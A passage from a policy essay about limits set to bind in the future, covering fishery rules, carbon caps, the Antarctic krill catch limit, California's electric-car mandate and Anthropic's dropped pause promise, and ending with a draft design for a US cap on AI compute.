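Fisheries managers have used formulas for longer. A harvest rule states in advance how the catch limit will follow from the latest estimate of the stock, so that managers don't have to bargain over each bad year. The American rule for Pacific sardine is

catch limit = (stock − 150,000 tonnes) × harvest rate × 0.87

where 0.87 is the share of the stock assumed to be in US waters, and the harvest rate depends on sea temperature. Below 150,000 tonnes, the main fishery closes.

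The rule soon required severe cuts. With the harvest rate at 15%, the 2012 catch limit was 109,000 tonnes, based on an estimated stock of about 988,000 tonnes. The next year's limit was 66,000 tonnes, based on an estimate of 660,000, and the 2014–15 limit was under 29,000 tonnes, based on an estimate of 370,000. In 2015 the estimate fell to 97,000 tonnes, and managers closed the main fishery and kept it closed for the following decade. The stock collapsed even though managers had followed the rule, and critics argued that the limits had stayed too high while it was shrinking.

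Other managers have changed or ignored their rules when cuts came due:

- Iceland decided in 1995 to limit its cod catch to 25% of the fishable stock. In 2000, when a lower stock estimate would have meant a sharp cut, the government limited changes in the catch to 30,000 tonnes a year. In 2007 it lowered the rate to 20% and cut the catch limit by a third.
- The EU's 2008 cod plan required automatic yearly cuts in fishing until stocks recovered. In December 2012 ministers gave themselves the power to suspend the cuts. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2015 because they had left out the European Parliament.
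- Countries fishing for skipjack tuna in the Indian Ocean adopted a harvest rule in 2016. It produced a limit of about 470,000 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020. Boats exceeded it by about 30% in 2018 and stayed above it in the next two years.

These are a few well-known cases, not a survey, but they suggest that a formula for the size of a cut is not enough unless someone is also responsible for making it. A single national regulator applied the sardine rule, and since 2006 American law has barred regional councils from setting catch limits above what their scientific advisers recommend. The tuna commission, by contrast, had agreed on a total without dividing it among countries, so no particular country had to cut its catch.

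### Price ceilings

A price ceiling loosens the quota when allowances become expensive. Under a hard ceiling, the government sells as many allowances as firms want at a fixed price, so the quota stops limiting the total once the market price reaches that level. California adopted such a ceiling in 2021, at $65 a tonne, rising each year. Under a softer version, the government releases a limited number of extra allowances when the price reaches a set trigger.

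The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative introduced the softer version in 2014, along with a lower cap. The states would sell up to 5 million extra allowances in 2014 if the price reached $4, and up to 10 million in 2015 if it reached $6. Firms bought all 5 million at the first auction in March 2014 and all 10 million in September 2015. The extra allowances came to about 8% of the two years' combined caps, and the states sold them while power plants were emitting less than the cap.

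A ceiling set too low is a particular problem for anticipatory quotas because it removes the reward for cutting early and adds allowances that firms can save for the strict years.

The EU's second emissions trading system, for heating and road fuel, also has a price trigger. Under the 2023 law, a reserve would release 20 million allowances if the price stayed above €45, adjusted for inflation, for two months. A deal reached in June 2026, before the quota had applied to anyone, would make it more flexible by quadrupling the maximum yearly release, according to Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 Market Stability Reserve* (2026).

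### Paying the people who lose

Compensation can make a quota harder to change, but drafters have to decide which change they want to discourage. New Zealand gave fishing companies rights to fixed tonnages in 1986, so the government had to buy rights back to lower a catch limit. When scientists found that orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish, needed large cuts, the buybacks looked likely to be very expensive. In 1990 the government changed the rights into percentages of the total catch, so that holders would bear the cost of any cut. By compensating holders for cuts, the original rule had discouraged the change a fisheries manager most needs to be able to make.

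Germany's carbon contracts protect firms against a low carbon price. The government agrees a carbon price with a company that builds a cleaner plant. If allowances cost less than that price, the government pays the company the difference, and if they cost more, the company pays the government. If the government helps to loosen the EU cap, allowances become cheaper and its own costs under the contracts rise. Germany awarded the first fifteen contracts in 2024. The contracts cover only the companies that win them, and Germany is only one of the 27 member states that vote on the cap.

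Inventors need a different kind of protection. In *Pollution permits and environmental innovation*, Laffont and Tirole (1996) consider an inventor who might develop a device that removes all pollution. A patent stops rivals from copying the device, but the government can still sell pollution permits, which are a substitute for it. Once the device exists, the government wants everyone to use it cheaply, so it offers permits for free, which forces the inventor to charge almost nothing. The patent is then worthless, and the inventor, foreseeing this, does no research.

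A government could promise to issue a fixed number of permits in advance and none later. In the model, this restores some research, but not enough. It also wastes the invention, because firms can use the permits they already hold at no cost, so pollution stays at the level it would have reached without the invention.

Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let holders either use a permit or sell it back to the government at a price fixed in advance. If that price is €30, a holder who uses a one-tonne permit gives up €30. An inventor can therefore charge just under €30 a tonne for a device that cleans up the pollution, and the holder buys it and returns the permit. Pollution falls without any change to the quota. The weakness is that the government must set the price before it knows what the invention will cost, and must honour it afterwards.

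The effect of weak commitment also depends on the kind of investment. In Laffont and Tirole's companion study, *Pollution Permits and Compliance Strategies* (1996), firms invest in equipment for their own use instead of an invention everyone can use. Selling permits only when they are needed leads these firms to invest too much, and a futures market reduces the excess.

### How much flexibility to allow

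Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, describe the central trade-off. Investors want predictable policy, but a government that commits firmly can't easily respond to new information about climate damage or costs, or to changes in what voters want. The paper's partial remedies are long-term legislation, an independent agency, and giving investors a financial stake in the market.

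People who favour rigid rules argue that every exception encourages firms to wait for the next one. People who favour flexible rules reply that a government facing an unbearable cap will abolish it, which is worse for investors than a moderate increase in allowances. Suppose allowances would cost €120 under a rigid cap with a 50% chance of survival, and nothing if the cap were abolished. An investor who ignores risk then expects a price of €60. A price ceiling of €80 may make the cap more likely to survive. The investor would expect €72 if the chance of survival rose to 90%, but only €48 if it rose to 60%. In this example, the ceiling encourages investment only if it raises the chance of survival above 75%, and no study has measured the effect of a ceiling on that chance.

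The EU's cod plan supports the case for flexibility, since ministers overrode its automatic cuts within four years. Iceland's experience supports both sides. Iceland weakened its rule in 2000, just when the rule called for a cut, but the government kept the rule and made it stricter seven years later.

The Montreal Protocol allowed only narrow exceptions. When the CFC limit for developed countries reached zero in 1996, members could jointly permit production for uses they agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers, but refrigerator manufacturers could not expect to qualify. Drafters can limit how much flexibility weakens a quota's credibility by defining exceptions narrowly and in advance, and by requiring a larger majority to loosen the quota than to tighten it. Companies will then lobby over the definition, but before they know which of them will need an exception.

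## What happened when distant limits came due

Rules for changing a quota matter most when use gets close to the limit. Antarctic krill boats reached their catch limit in 2025, 34 years after governments first agreed on the number. The EU's emissions cap is on course to reach zero around 2039, and governments are already arguing over whether it should. Two other limits are not strictly quotas, but like the first two, they restricted no one when they were adopted. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to make a minimum share of their cars electric from 1998, in effect capping the share that burn petrol. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind them.

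### Antarctic krill

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat. Companies process them into fish feed, pet food and dietary supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 countries and the EU, sets the catch limits.

In 1991 the commission limited the krill catch in the south-west Atlantic, where nearly all krill fishing now takes place, to 1.5 million tonnes a season. Members worried that boats might crowd into one small area and damage the wildlife there, so they agreed to set separate limits for smaller areas if the catch ever passed 620,000 tonnes. According to CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026), this number was the sum of the largest catches that boats had ever taken in each part of the region. It does not depend on how many krill there are. It was about 45% above the most that boats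 had caught in the whole region in one year, which was 425,900 tonnes by CCAMLR's figures.

The gap between the catch and the limits then grew. After the Soviet Union broke up, its distant-water fleet left, and in 2000 the catch was only 113,000 tonnes. A survey that year estimated 56 million tonnes of krill in the region, and the commission raised the larger limit to 4 million tonnes. It revised that limit to 3.47 million in 2007 and later to 5.61 million, but it has never raised the 620,000-tonne figure. In 2007 it named this figure the "trigger level" and made it a firm ceiling until members divided the larger limit between small areas, which they have never done. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) keeps the ceiling in force with no expiry date. According to The Fish Site, the trigger level is about 11% of the larger limit and less than 1% of the latest estimate of the krill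 stock.

In 2009 members added a rule that spread the 620,000 tonnes among four areas. The area limits added up to 130% of the total, which left boats some choice of where to fish.

| Area | Limit under the 2009 rule (tonnes) | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 (25%) | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 (45%) | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 (45%) | 156,920 | 5,022 |
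| South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 (15%) | 0 | 0 |
| Whole region | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

The limit for the whole region restricted nobody until 2025, but the one for the Peninsula began to bind much sooner. From 2013 to 2024 boats took between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes there every year, while the catch elsewhere grew from 63,000 to 334,000 tonnes. The fleet was evidently filling the Peninsula's limit and then fishing elsewhere.

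The total catch grew by about 6% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate it would have reached 620,000 tonnes in 2027 or 2028. It reached that level on 1 August 2025, four months before the season ended, and CCAMLR closed the fishery early for the first time. The 2009 rule had expired at the end of November 2024, just before that season began.

Members had been renewing the rule one year at a time. According to CCAMLR's record, most of them were willing at the October 2024 meeting to renew it for another year and then try higher catch limits for three years, provided everyone also agreed to a protected area around the Peninsula. China argued that the higher limits should not depend on the protected area, and Russia rejected the combination altogether. The chair then proposed renewing the rule by itself, but members could not agree on that either.

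Accounts differ on who was responsible. Walters (2026), in *The krill crisis*, names China and Russia. In CCAMLR's record of the October 2025 meeting, the Australian and American delegates blame a single member without naming it. China's delegates had described the expiry as a natural result of the rule's wording.

Without the rule, boats took more than twice the old limit from the Peninsula in 2025. By the end of July the fleet had caught 46% more krill than by the same date a year earlier. CCAMLR's scientists concluded that the Peninsula catch could not have been so high under the old rule, though sea ice and the patchy distribution of krill may also have affected where boats went. It is harder to judge how much the expiry added to the total catch, because boats kept out of the Peninsula could have gone to South Georgia, as they had the year before.

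Voluntary restraint did not replace the rule. Some members recalled that the industry's association had promised to keep to the old division but that its boats had not. Chile said its own industry left the Peninsula once the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes.

Norway and China, which took 52% and 37% of the 2025 catch, want a larger limit. Norway's proposal at the October 2025 meeting would have raised it to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). A higher limit had some scientific support. In 2022 the commission's scientists calculated a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula alone, but most members considered this safe only if boats spread their catch over the area and the year, and if the protected area existed.

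Chile refused any increase in the krill quota without the protected area, which it and Argentina had proposed years earlier. The EU and South Korea also wanted better monitoring of the fleet. China replied that boats naturally gather where the krill are, and that this had caused no ecological harm. Matts Johansen, head of the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine, said in *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026) that China rejected the protected area after other countries had rejected the new quota.

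Johansen also described a campaign of meetings with governments ahead of the 2026 session, including a trip to China. Meanwhile, Norway's operator planned a fourth vessel, and China went from four vessels to five in 2025 and licensed a sixth for 2026. An extra vessel makes sense if its owner expects a higher limit, but it also makes sense under the present one. CCAMLR does not divide the 620,000 tonnes between countries, so a company can gain by catching more before the fishery closes. The fleet reached the limit again on 12 August 2026.

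The next meeting ended on 30 October 2026 without new krill rules or protected areas (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). Members agreed to hold another round of talks before their 2027 session, and China submitted its own proposal for a protected area (Eco News, *The Tide Is Turning*, 2026). Conservation groups responded by calling for a boycott of all krill products (Karim, *Growing Movement Boycotts Krill Products as CCAMLR Fails to Protect Antarctic Ecosystems*, 2026).

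The commission decides by consensus, so any member can block a new decision. The 620,000-tonne limit on the total catch has no expiry date, so Norway and China cannot raise it without the consent of Chile and everyone else. The 2009 rule about where boats could take that catch could be renewed only if all members agreed, so a country that disliked it could end it by withholding consent, and the rule has since lapsed.

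Australia counted the survival of the limit as a conservation success, but also said it expected catch limits to rise eventually. Members have kept the limit at 620,000 tonnes largely because they cannot agree on what should accompany a higher one, and two seasons are too few to show how long that stalemate will last.

### The EU emissions cap after 2030

The EU's emissions cap fell by 1.7% of a fixed starting amount each year up to 2020, and by 2.2% a year from 2021 to 2023. In 2023, legislators raised the yearly cut to 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028. Unless they change the law, the 4.4% cut continues after 2030 until no allowances are left to issue. *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), an explainer from the news site Carbon Brief, says this will happen in 2039.

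On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the yearly cut to 3.7% for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% for 2036 to 2040. The table shows what the cap would then be as a percentage of the fixed starting amount, assuming it is about 41% in 2030. The last row assumes that the 1.7% cut continues after 2040, which the Commission has not proposed.

| Year | Under the 2023 law | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
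| 2030 | 41% | 41% |
| 2035 | 19% | 23% |
| 2039 | 1% | 16% |
| 2040 | 0 | 14% |
| 2045 | 0 | 6% |

On that assumption, the EU would issue its last allowances in 2048. In its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), the European Commission commits only to continued supply "into the 2040s".

The fixed amount is roughly 2 billion tonnes, so the proposal would add about 1.3 billion tonnes of allowances by 2040 and about 2.3 billion by 2048. Critics give similar estimates of the extra emissions, with 1.4 billion tonnes from Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, and 2 billion from the conservation group WWF. Because firms can save allowances, a larger supply in the 2030s would also lower the price today and weaken the incentive to cut emissions well before 2031.

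Most of the pressure to loosen the cap came from governments worried about heavy industry. In March 2026 ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the system an "existential risk" for key industries. Italy had earlier asked the EU to suspend it. France and others wanted the cap to fall more slowly. Some steel and chemical companies complained about the cost.

On the other side, Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries urged the Commission not to gut the system. Dozens of investment organisations asked governments to keep it robust and predictable, which is unsurprising because they had already put money into cleaner plants. WindEurope, the wind industry's association, warned that the proposal could slow the shift away from fossil fuels.

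The Commission argued mainly that continuing the present rate beyond 2030 was not realistic, and that a cap of zero around 2040 went further than EU climate law requires. The law's 2040 target is a 90% cut in emissions from the 1990 level, which leaves some room for industries that are hard to clean up. The Commission also said the slower path would give companies more time and certainty.

The legal argument is stronger than critics allow. Legislators chose the 4.4% rate to meet a target for 2030, and the 2039 end date followed from leaving that rate in place. But anyone could calculate that date from the law, and a company that built a clean steelworks because of it would lose part of its expected return if the date moved. The claim about certainty is weaker, because a government that revises its cap to make it more predictable also shows that it will revise it. Kirsten Scholl of the think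 tank Epico welcomed the flexibility but doubted whether the proposal does enough for companies that had committed to cutting emissions early.

Other parts of the package would also make the system less strict. Companies would receive free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034 if they invest in cutting emissions in the EU. The Market Stability Reserve, which takes surplus allowances off the market, would absorb them at half the present rate from 2028. Ten countries asked the Commission to reconsider the separate system for heating and road fuel. The request failed, but that system's start had already been delayed from 2027 to 2028.

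By late July 2026, governments had not yet negotiated their position and the European Parliament had not yet voted. Ireland, which chairs the governments' meetings in the second half of 2026, wanted a deal by the end of the year. An earlier planning document had set a target of the first quarter of 2027. Either date would be unusually quick for a law this technical.

If negotiations fail, the 4.4% cut stays in force. Supporters of the present cap therefore need only the Parliament or enough governments to represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Spain and the Netherlands together have about 15%, so they would need larger allies.

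### California's electric-car mandate

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, ordered the largest carmakers to make cars with no exhaust emissions at least 2% of their California sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, which no large carmaker was selling. The first requirement was more than seven years away and would have come to roughly 20,000 cars a year.

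Carmakers started to invest in electric vehicles. In 1991 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler set up a joint battery research programme with the federal government, with a budget of about $260 million. General Motors began leasing an electric car, the EV1, in December 1996, and Toyota, Honda, Ford, Nissan and Chrysler each produced small numbers of electric vehicles. Not all of this was a response to the mandate, since General Motors had shown the EV1 prototype in January 1990, eight months before the board acted. The prototype probably encouraged the board to think that electric cars were feasible.

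The companies also lobbied against the requirement, arguing that the batteries of the time gave too little range and that customers would not pay the extra cost. Oil companies campaigned against plans to let electricity companies recover the cost of charging stations from their customers. In late 1995 an expert panel appointed by the board found that better batteries would not be ready for mass production before about 2000.

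In March 1996, less than two years before the first quota was due to take effect, the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In exchange, carmakers promised to put a demonstration fleet of electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide earlier than federal law required.

The 2003 requirement then shrank as well. In 1998 the board decided that very clean petrol cars could count for up to six of the ten percentage points. In 2001 it lowered the minimum share for fully emission-free cars to two points. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and several dealers sued, and in June 2002 a federal judge blocked the rule. Part of it gave credit for hybrids, and the judge thought this probably amounted to regulating fuel economy, which federal law reserves for the national government. In 2003 the board let carmakers comply by building a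 combined 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008.

Over those years, carmakers put only a few thousand electric cars on California's roads. General Motors made about 1,100 EV1s, stopped production in 1999, and later took back the leased cars and crushed most of them. The timing suggests the mandate had sustained at least part of the effort, but high costs and weak demand would also explain why the companies gave up, and there are no similar carmakers without a mandate to compare them with.

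The mandate survived and eventually became much stricter. In 2012 the board adopted requirements that would reach about 15% of sales by 2025. In 2022 it raised them to 35% for 2026 and 100% for 2035, with some room for plug-in hybrids. Batteries had become far cheaper by then, and about a quarter of new cars sold in California in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids.

The mandate may have survived partly because it benefited at least one carmaker. Carmakers that fell short could buy credits from those that sold more electric cars than they had to. Tesla, founded in 2003, earned about $68 million from these credits in the first quarter of 2013, when its total profit was $11 million.

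California needs federal permission for its car rules. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the permission for the 2022 rule, six months before its 35% requirement would have applied in full. California and ten other states sued. The board could always loosen the mandate on its own, but it could tighten it only as far as the federal government and the courts allowed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

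Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels, an idea taken from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required protections against theft and misuse. If a model reached a level before that level's protections were ready, Anthropic would stop scaling up its models or delay their release until the protections were in place.

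The promise specified no quantity, so one cannot calculate when it would bind. Whether it would ever restrict Anthropic depended on whether the company's models improved faster than its protections. In 2023, Anthropic's models were well below the level that called for new protections, so the company gave up little by making the promise.

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the next level, which covers models that could substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It switched on the stronger protections and released the model without a pause. On the most favourable reading, the prospect of a pause had made Anthropic prepare in time, as an anticipatory limit should. But days before the release, the company had also relaxed the standard slightly by specifying that the required security did not have to stop sophisticated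 insiders from stealing the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the unilateral promise. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety work. It would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was substantial.

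Anthropic mainly argued that if only the most careful developer pauses, the less careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while rivals pushed ahead.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some protections for the highest levels, such as security against the most capable states, were probably beyond what any company could achieve alone.

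Critics answered that a promise to stop matters only if it is kept when stopping is expensive. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so the argument about rivals applied just as much then. The cost of keeping the promise had changed far more, because Anthropic's spending on compute had been quadrupling each year, and much of that capacity would have little use during a long pause.

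Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw a draft and found the change understandable, but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were falling behind the models. Painter also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

The 2023 policy may still have accomplished something, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Neither copied Anthropic's firm promise to pause, though, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

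Anthropic's reasoning resembles the flood plain example. In 2023 the company gained from making the promise, because it reassured the public and might lead others to follow. By 2026 the promise had already had those effects, and only the burden of keeping it remained. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up to represent the public interest, without the agreement of any rival, regulator or court.

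### Comparing the four

The krill rules take up two rows because the total catch limit and the rule dividing it between areas met different fates.

| Limit | Adopted | When it began to bind | Change and timing | Direction | Who could block the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krill, total catch | 1991, firm ceiling from 2007 | August 2025 | None by November 2026 | None | Any CCAMLR member |
| Krill, limits by area | 2009 | About 2013 at the Peninsula | Expired in 2024, after binding | Looser | Nobody: renewal needed every member |
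| EU cap after 2030 | 2023 | Due from 2031 | Proposed in 2026, before those years | Looser | The Parliament, or governments with over 35% of the population |
| California's car mandate | 1990 | Due in 1998 | 1996 to 2003, before the original shares applied | Looser, then tighter from 2012 | Nobody outside the board |
| Anthropic's promise | 2023 | Never known to have bound | 2026, before any pause | Looser | Nobody outside Anthropic |

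Limits that were easier to change were loosened or dropped sooner. Anthropic and California's board could each change their limits on their own, and did so before anyone had to comply in full. American officials withdrew the rule on AI chip exports without a vote, two days before exporters had to comply. The EU needs a broad majority, and three years after adopting its limits for the 2030s, it has a proposal to change them but no new law. CCAMLR needs every member to agree, and its total catch limit has stayed the same through two early closures of the fishery.

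Other explanations fit the same facts. Krill fishing is a small industry in which two countries take almost nine-tenths of the catch, so a strict limit hurts few people. Carmakers and steelworks employ hundreds of thousands, and their governments would push hard for relief under any voting rule. Anthropic faced rivals that had made no such promise, while the krill limit applies to every member's boats. One case for each type of voting rule is too few to separate the rule's effect from those of the other differences.

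A limit that is easy to change can also be tightened as well as loosened. The California board that gave up the 1998 date later demanded far more than 10%. The states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative cut their cap by 45% while it was restricting nobody. Members of the Montreal Protocol moved up the end of CFCs under a procedure designed to make changes easier. In all three cases, governments tightened a limit when the alternatives had become cheaper or the limit was not yet costing users much.

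The sample is also far too small to show how often distant limits fail. Three limits remain if we exclude the EU cap, whose fate is undecided, and count only the krill total among the krill rules. Two of the three were loosened before they would have hurt. Even if the three were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 9% to 99%.

These limits are not a random sample, because people wrote about them only after somebody fought over them. A distant limit that takes effect on time without a dispute attracts little attention, which probably makes renegotiation look more common than it is. Limits that lawmakers abandoned so early that nobody remembers them would have the opposite effect. A fair test would list every limit of a given kind that governments adopted in some period, such as all the emissions caps of the 2000s, and follow each one to its binding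 date.

The four cases still rule out some sweeping claims. Krill boats have stopped early two years running, so limits don't always give way as soon as they bind. California's case shows that a limit can lose its original dates and still return in a stricter form, although that took 22 years and a much better battery. The cases best illustrate the importance of the default, meaning what happens if the people in charge of a limit fail to agree. Anyone trying to predict a limit's fate should look at the default, because the limit's defenders are relying on it in both the krill fishery and the EU.

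## Drafting a limit on AI compute that binds later

Most current proposals to limit AI compute would restrict companies from the first day, because their supporters think the most dangerous period is close. A few would bind only as compute grows, and others would start to bind on a date that depends on a number nobody has chosen yet.

### Limits that would bind at once

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. It also describes how governments could build up to the agreement in stages. A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of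 a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that draft, governments would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model, and a new international agency would review runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before they start.

By early 2025 the largest training run had already used more than a hundred times the limit. A fixed limit would still allow more capable systems over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then 10^24 operations will achieve in about two and a half years what 10^26 achieve now. The draft treaty therefore restricts some AI research and allows the agency to change the limit. The agency's head could change it at once for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. Keeping the change after that would need a majority of the votes cast on a 15-member council.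 Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to tighten or loosen the limit.

The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose for January 2027 covers all compute that makes models more capable, even if the work also improves safety. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. After a cut slightly milder than the cap requires, it uses 19% for the research and 51% to serve customers.

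Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since if the company in the example quadruples its total compute every year, 15% of the total will equal the original 64% after about 13 months. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

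*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimums instead. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, and by the same arithmetic the company would need 22 months to return to its old level of capabilities research. The paper also suggests a temporary pause, a limit on the risk a company may create, and a rule that companies use only models at least nine months old to automate their research.

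The last of these can become an anticipatory limit. If the government bars companies from using models above a certain capability level for research, and sets that level above today's best models, the rule restricts nobody until somebody builds a model that exceeds it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as similar to or slightly better than such rules. Because caps slow progress immediately, while delays and freezes have more effect in the long run, elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two.

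### Limits that would bind as compute grows

The best-known delayed limit is in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Larsen, Dean and Lifland. It describes a future in which the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

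According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. By the plan's estimate, the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together.

Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, nations also cap the growth of compute at one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system, and the proceeds fund a dividend for citizens. Governments auction the permits, which cover robots as well as compute, according to *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The computing power that companies devote to frontier models doubles about every six months, according to Epoch AI data cited by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) in *Redistributive Policies for the Times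 of Transformative AI*. At that pace the cap would bind immediately, but Plan A introduces it only in the early 2030s, so companies would have years to prepare. Under the plan, ordinary consumer chips would come under cap-and-trade only if output were heading for about twice today's level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. The limit could bind immediately or later, depending on the amount. If governments set it above the compute used in the largest training run so far, the treaty would restrict nobody at first.

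The other is a permit system for running models rather than training them. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. Each company would receive free allowances according to

allowances = operations performed × benchmark energy use per operation × adjustment factor

A company that uses less energy per operation than the benchmark has allowances left over, which it can sell or save. But if it doubles its operations, the formula doubles its allowances. Unless the government also fixes the total number of allowances, the formula works as an efficiency standard and does not limit compute.

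Their model has the same gap. A company chooses how many operations x to run by weighing performance against cost. If each operation costs a and an allowance costs b, it chooses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly extra operations improve performance. With k at 1 and both costs at 0.01, use falls from 10 without allowances to 7.1 with them. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that their system provably reduces computation. But the number of allowances does not appear in the formula, and the whole cut comes from the price b, which they assume. While allowances are plentiful, b is zero and use stays at 10.

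### A worked draft

Suppose Congress wants a limit on AI compute that restricts nobody when it passes. A bill introduced on 1 January 2027, when the 15% cap would also start, might contain these rules.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | AI chips installed in the United States, or abroad by American companies, in groups more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s |
| Level | Ten times the amount installed on the day of the bill's introduction |
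| Date | In force as soon as the law passes |
| Saving | Permits last one year and then expire, but the government sells some permits for later years in advance |
| Division | Free permits for chips already installed, an auction for the rest |
| Amendment | The regulator may lower the limit with a year's notice, and only Congress may raise it |

The unit is easy to count because the draft treaty already defines an "H100-equivalent" by the chip's speed, 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit that starts at that size would leave out nearly all individuals and many universities. A regulator that counts every chip doesn't have to make the hard decision about what each one is doing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest robust definition would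 treat all of an AI company's work as improving capabilities. They reject it because they think companies should be free to use the rest of their compute for safety research and for customers. A limit on installed chips has the same drawback, since it rations a hospital's AI service along with the next large training run. It also lets a company move compute from customers to research.

A limit of ten times today's compute would bind after about two and a half years at the forecast growth of 2.5-fold a year, which gives the regulator time to set up a register and test its inspections. Plan A estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, an uncertain estimate, the permitted compute will by then be equivalent to nearly 900 times today's compute running today's algorithms. The limit would not protect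 against a dangerous system in 2027. It makes more sense as a backstop on the size of the industry, or as a first step that the regulator can tighten.

The law should state the limit as a fixed number of chips. If it instead set the limit at ten times the number companies had installed at the end of next year, each extra chip they installed before then would raise the limit by ten.

If the limit takes effect immediately and counts installed chips, companies gain little by rushing to install more early, but nobody knows in advance when the limit will bind.

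A limit on AI compute needs stricter rules on saving permits than a carbon market does. Suppose companies could keep unused permits, and compute grew as forecast to 2.5 times today's level in 2027 and 6.25 times in 2028. The permits left over from those two years would let companies run 15.6 times today's compute in both 2029 and 2030. Those permits would be gone by 2031, and companies would have to switch off more than a third of their chips and would surely ask Congress for relief.

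If permits expire, though, their price stays at zero until the limit binds, and companies get no early price signal. Selling some of the 2030 permits in 2027 would create a price without raising the total number of permits, and would give the buyers a reason to defend the law. But a rich company could buy permits early to keep rivals out, so the law would need to cap how many one company may hold.

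Free permits for chips already installed make the law easier to pass and cover only a tenth of the total. Auctioning the rest gives new companies a chance and avoids rewarding past use. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as compute and robots. If they are right, free permits would become an enormous gift to whoever holds them, which is another reason to auction. But auctions favour rich bidders, and in the early years permits will sell for almost nothing unless the government sets a minimum price.

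The amendment rule makes tightening easier than loosening. It also stops a new administration from dropping the limit on its own, as happened to the American chip rule, though Congress can still repeal the law. The regulator could also be too cautious and delay valuable uses, so the draft treaty's provision for exceptions is worth copying. It would let two-thirds of the treaty's council approve larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

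### If growth is faster than forecast

The draft also needs a review that begins when installed compute reaches a quarter of the limit. Because the trigger is an amount of compute instead of a date, the review will come sooner if growth speeds up. The last two columns show how far below the uncapped path companies would have to stay a year after the limit binds. The first assumes the limit stays fixed, and the second assumes it doubles every year from the binding date, as Plan A would allow.

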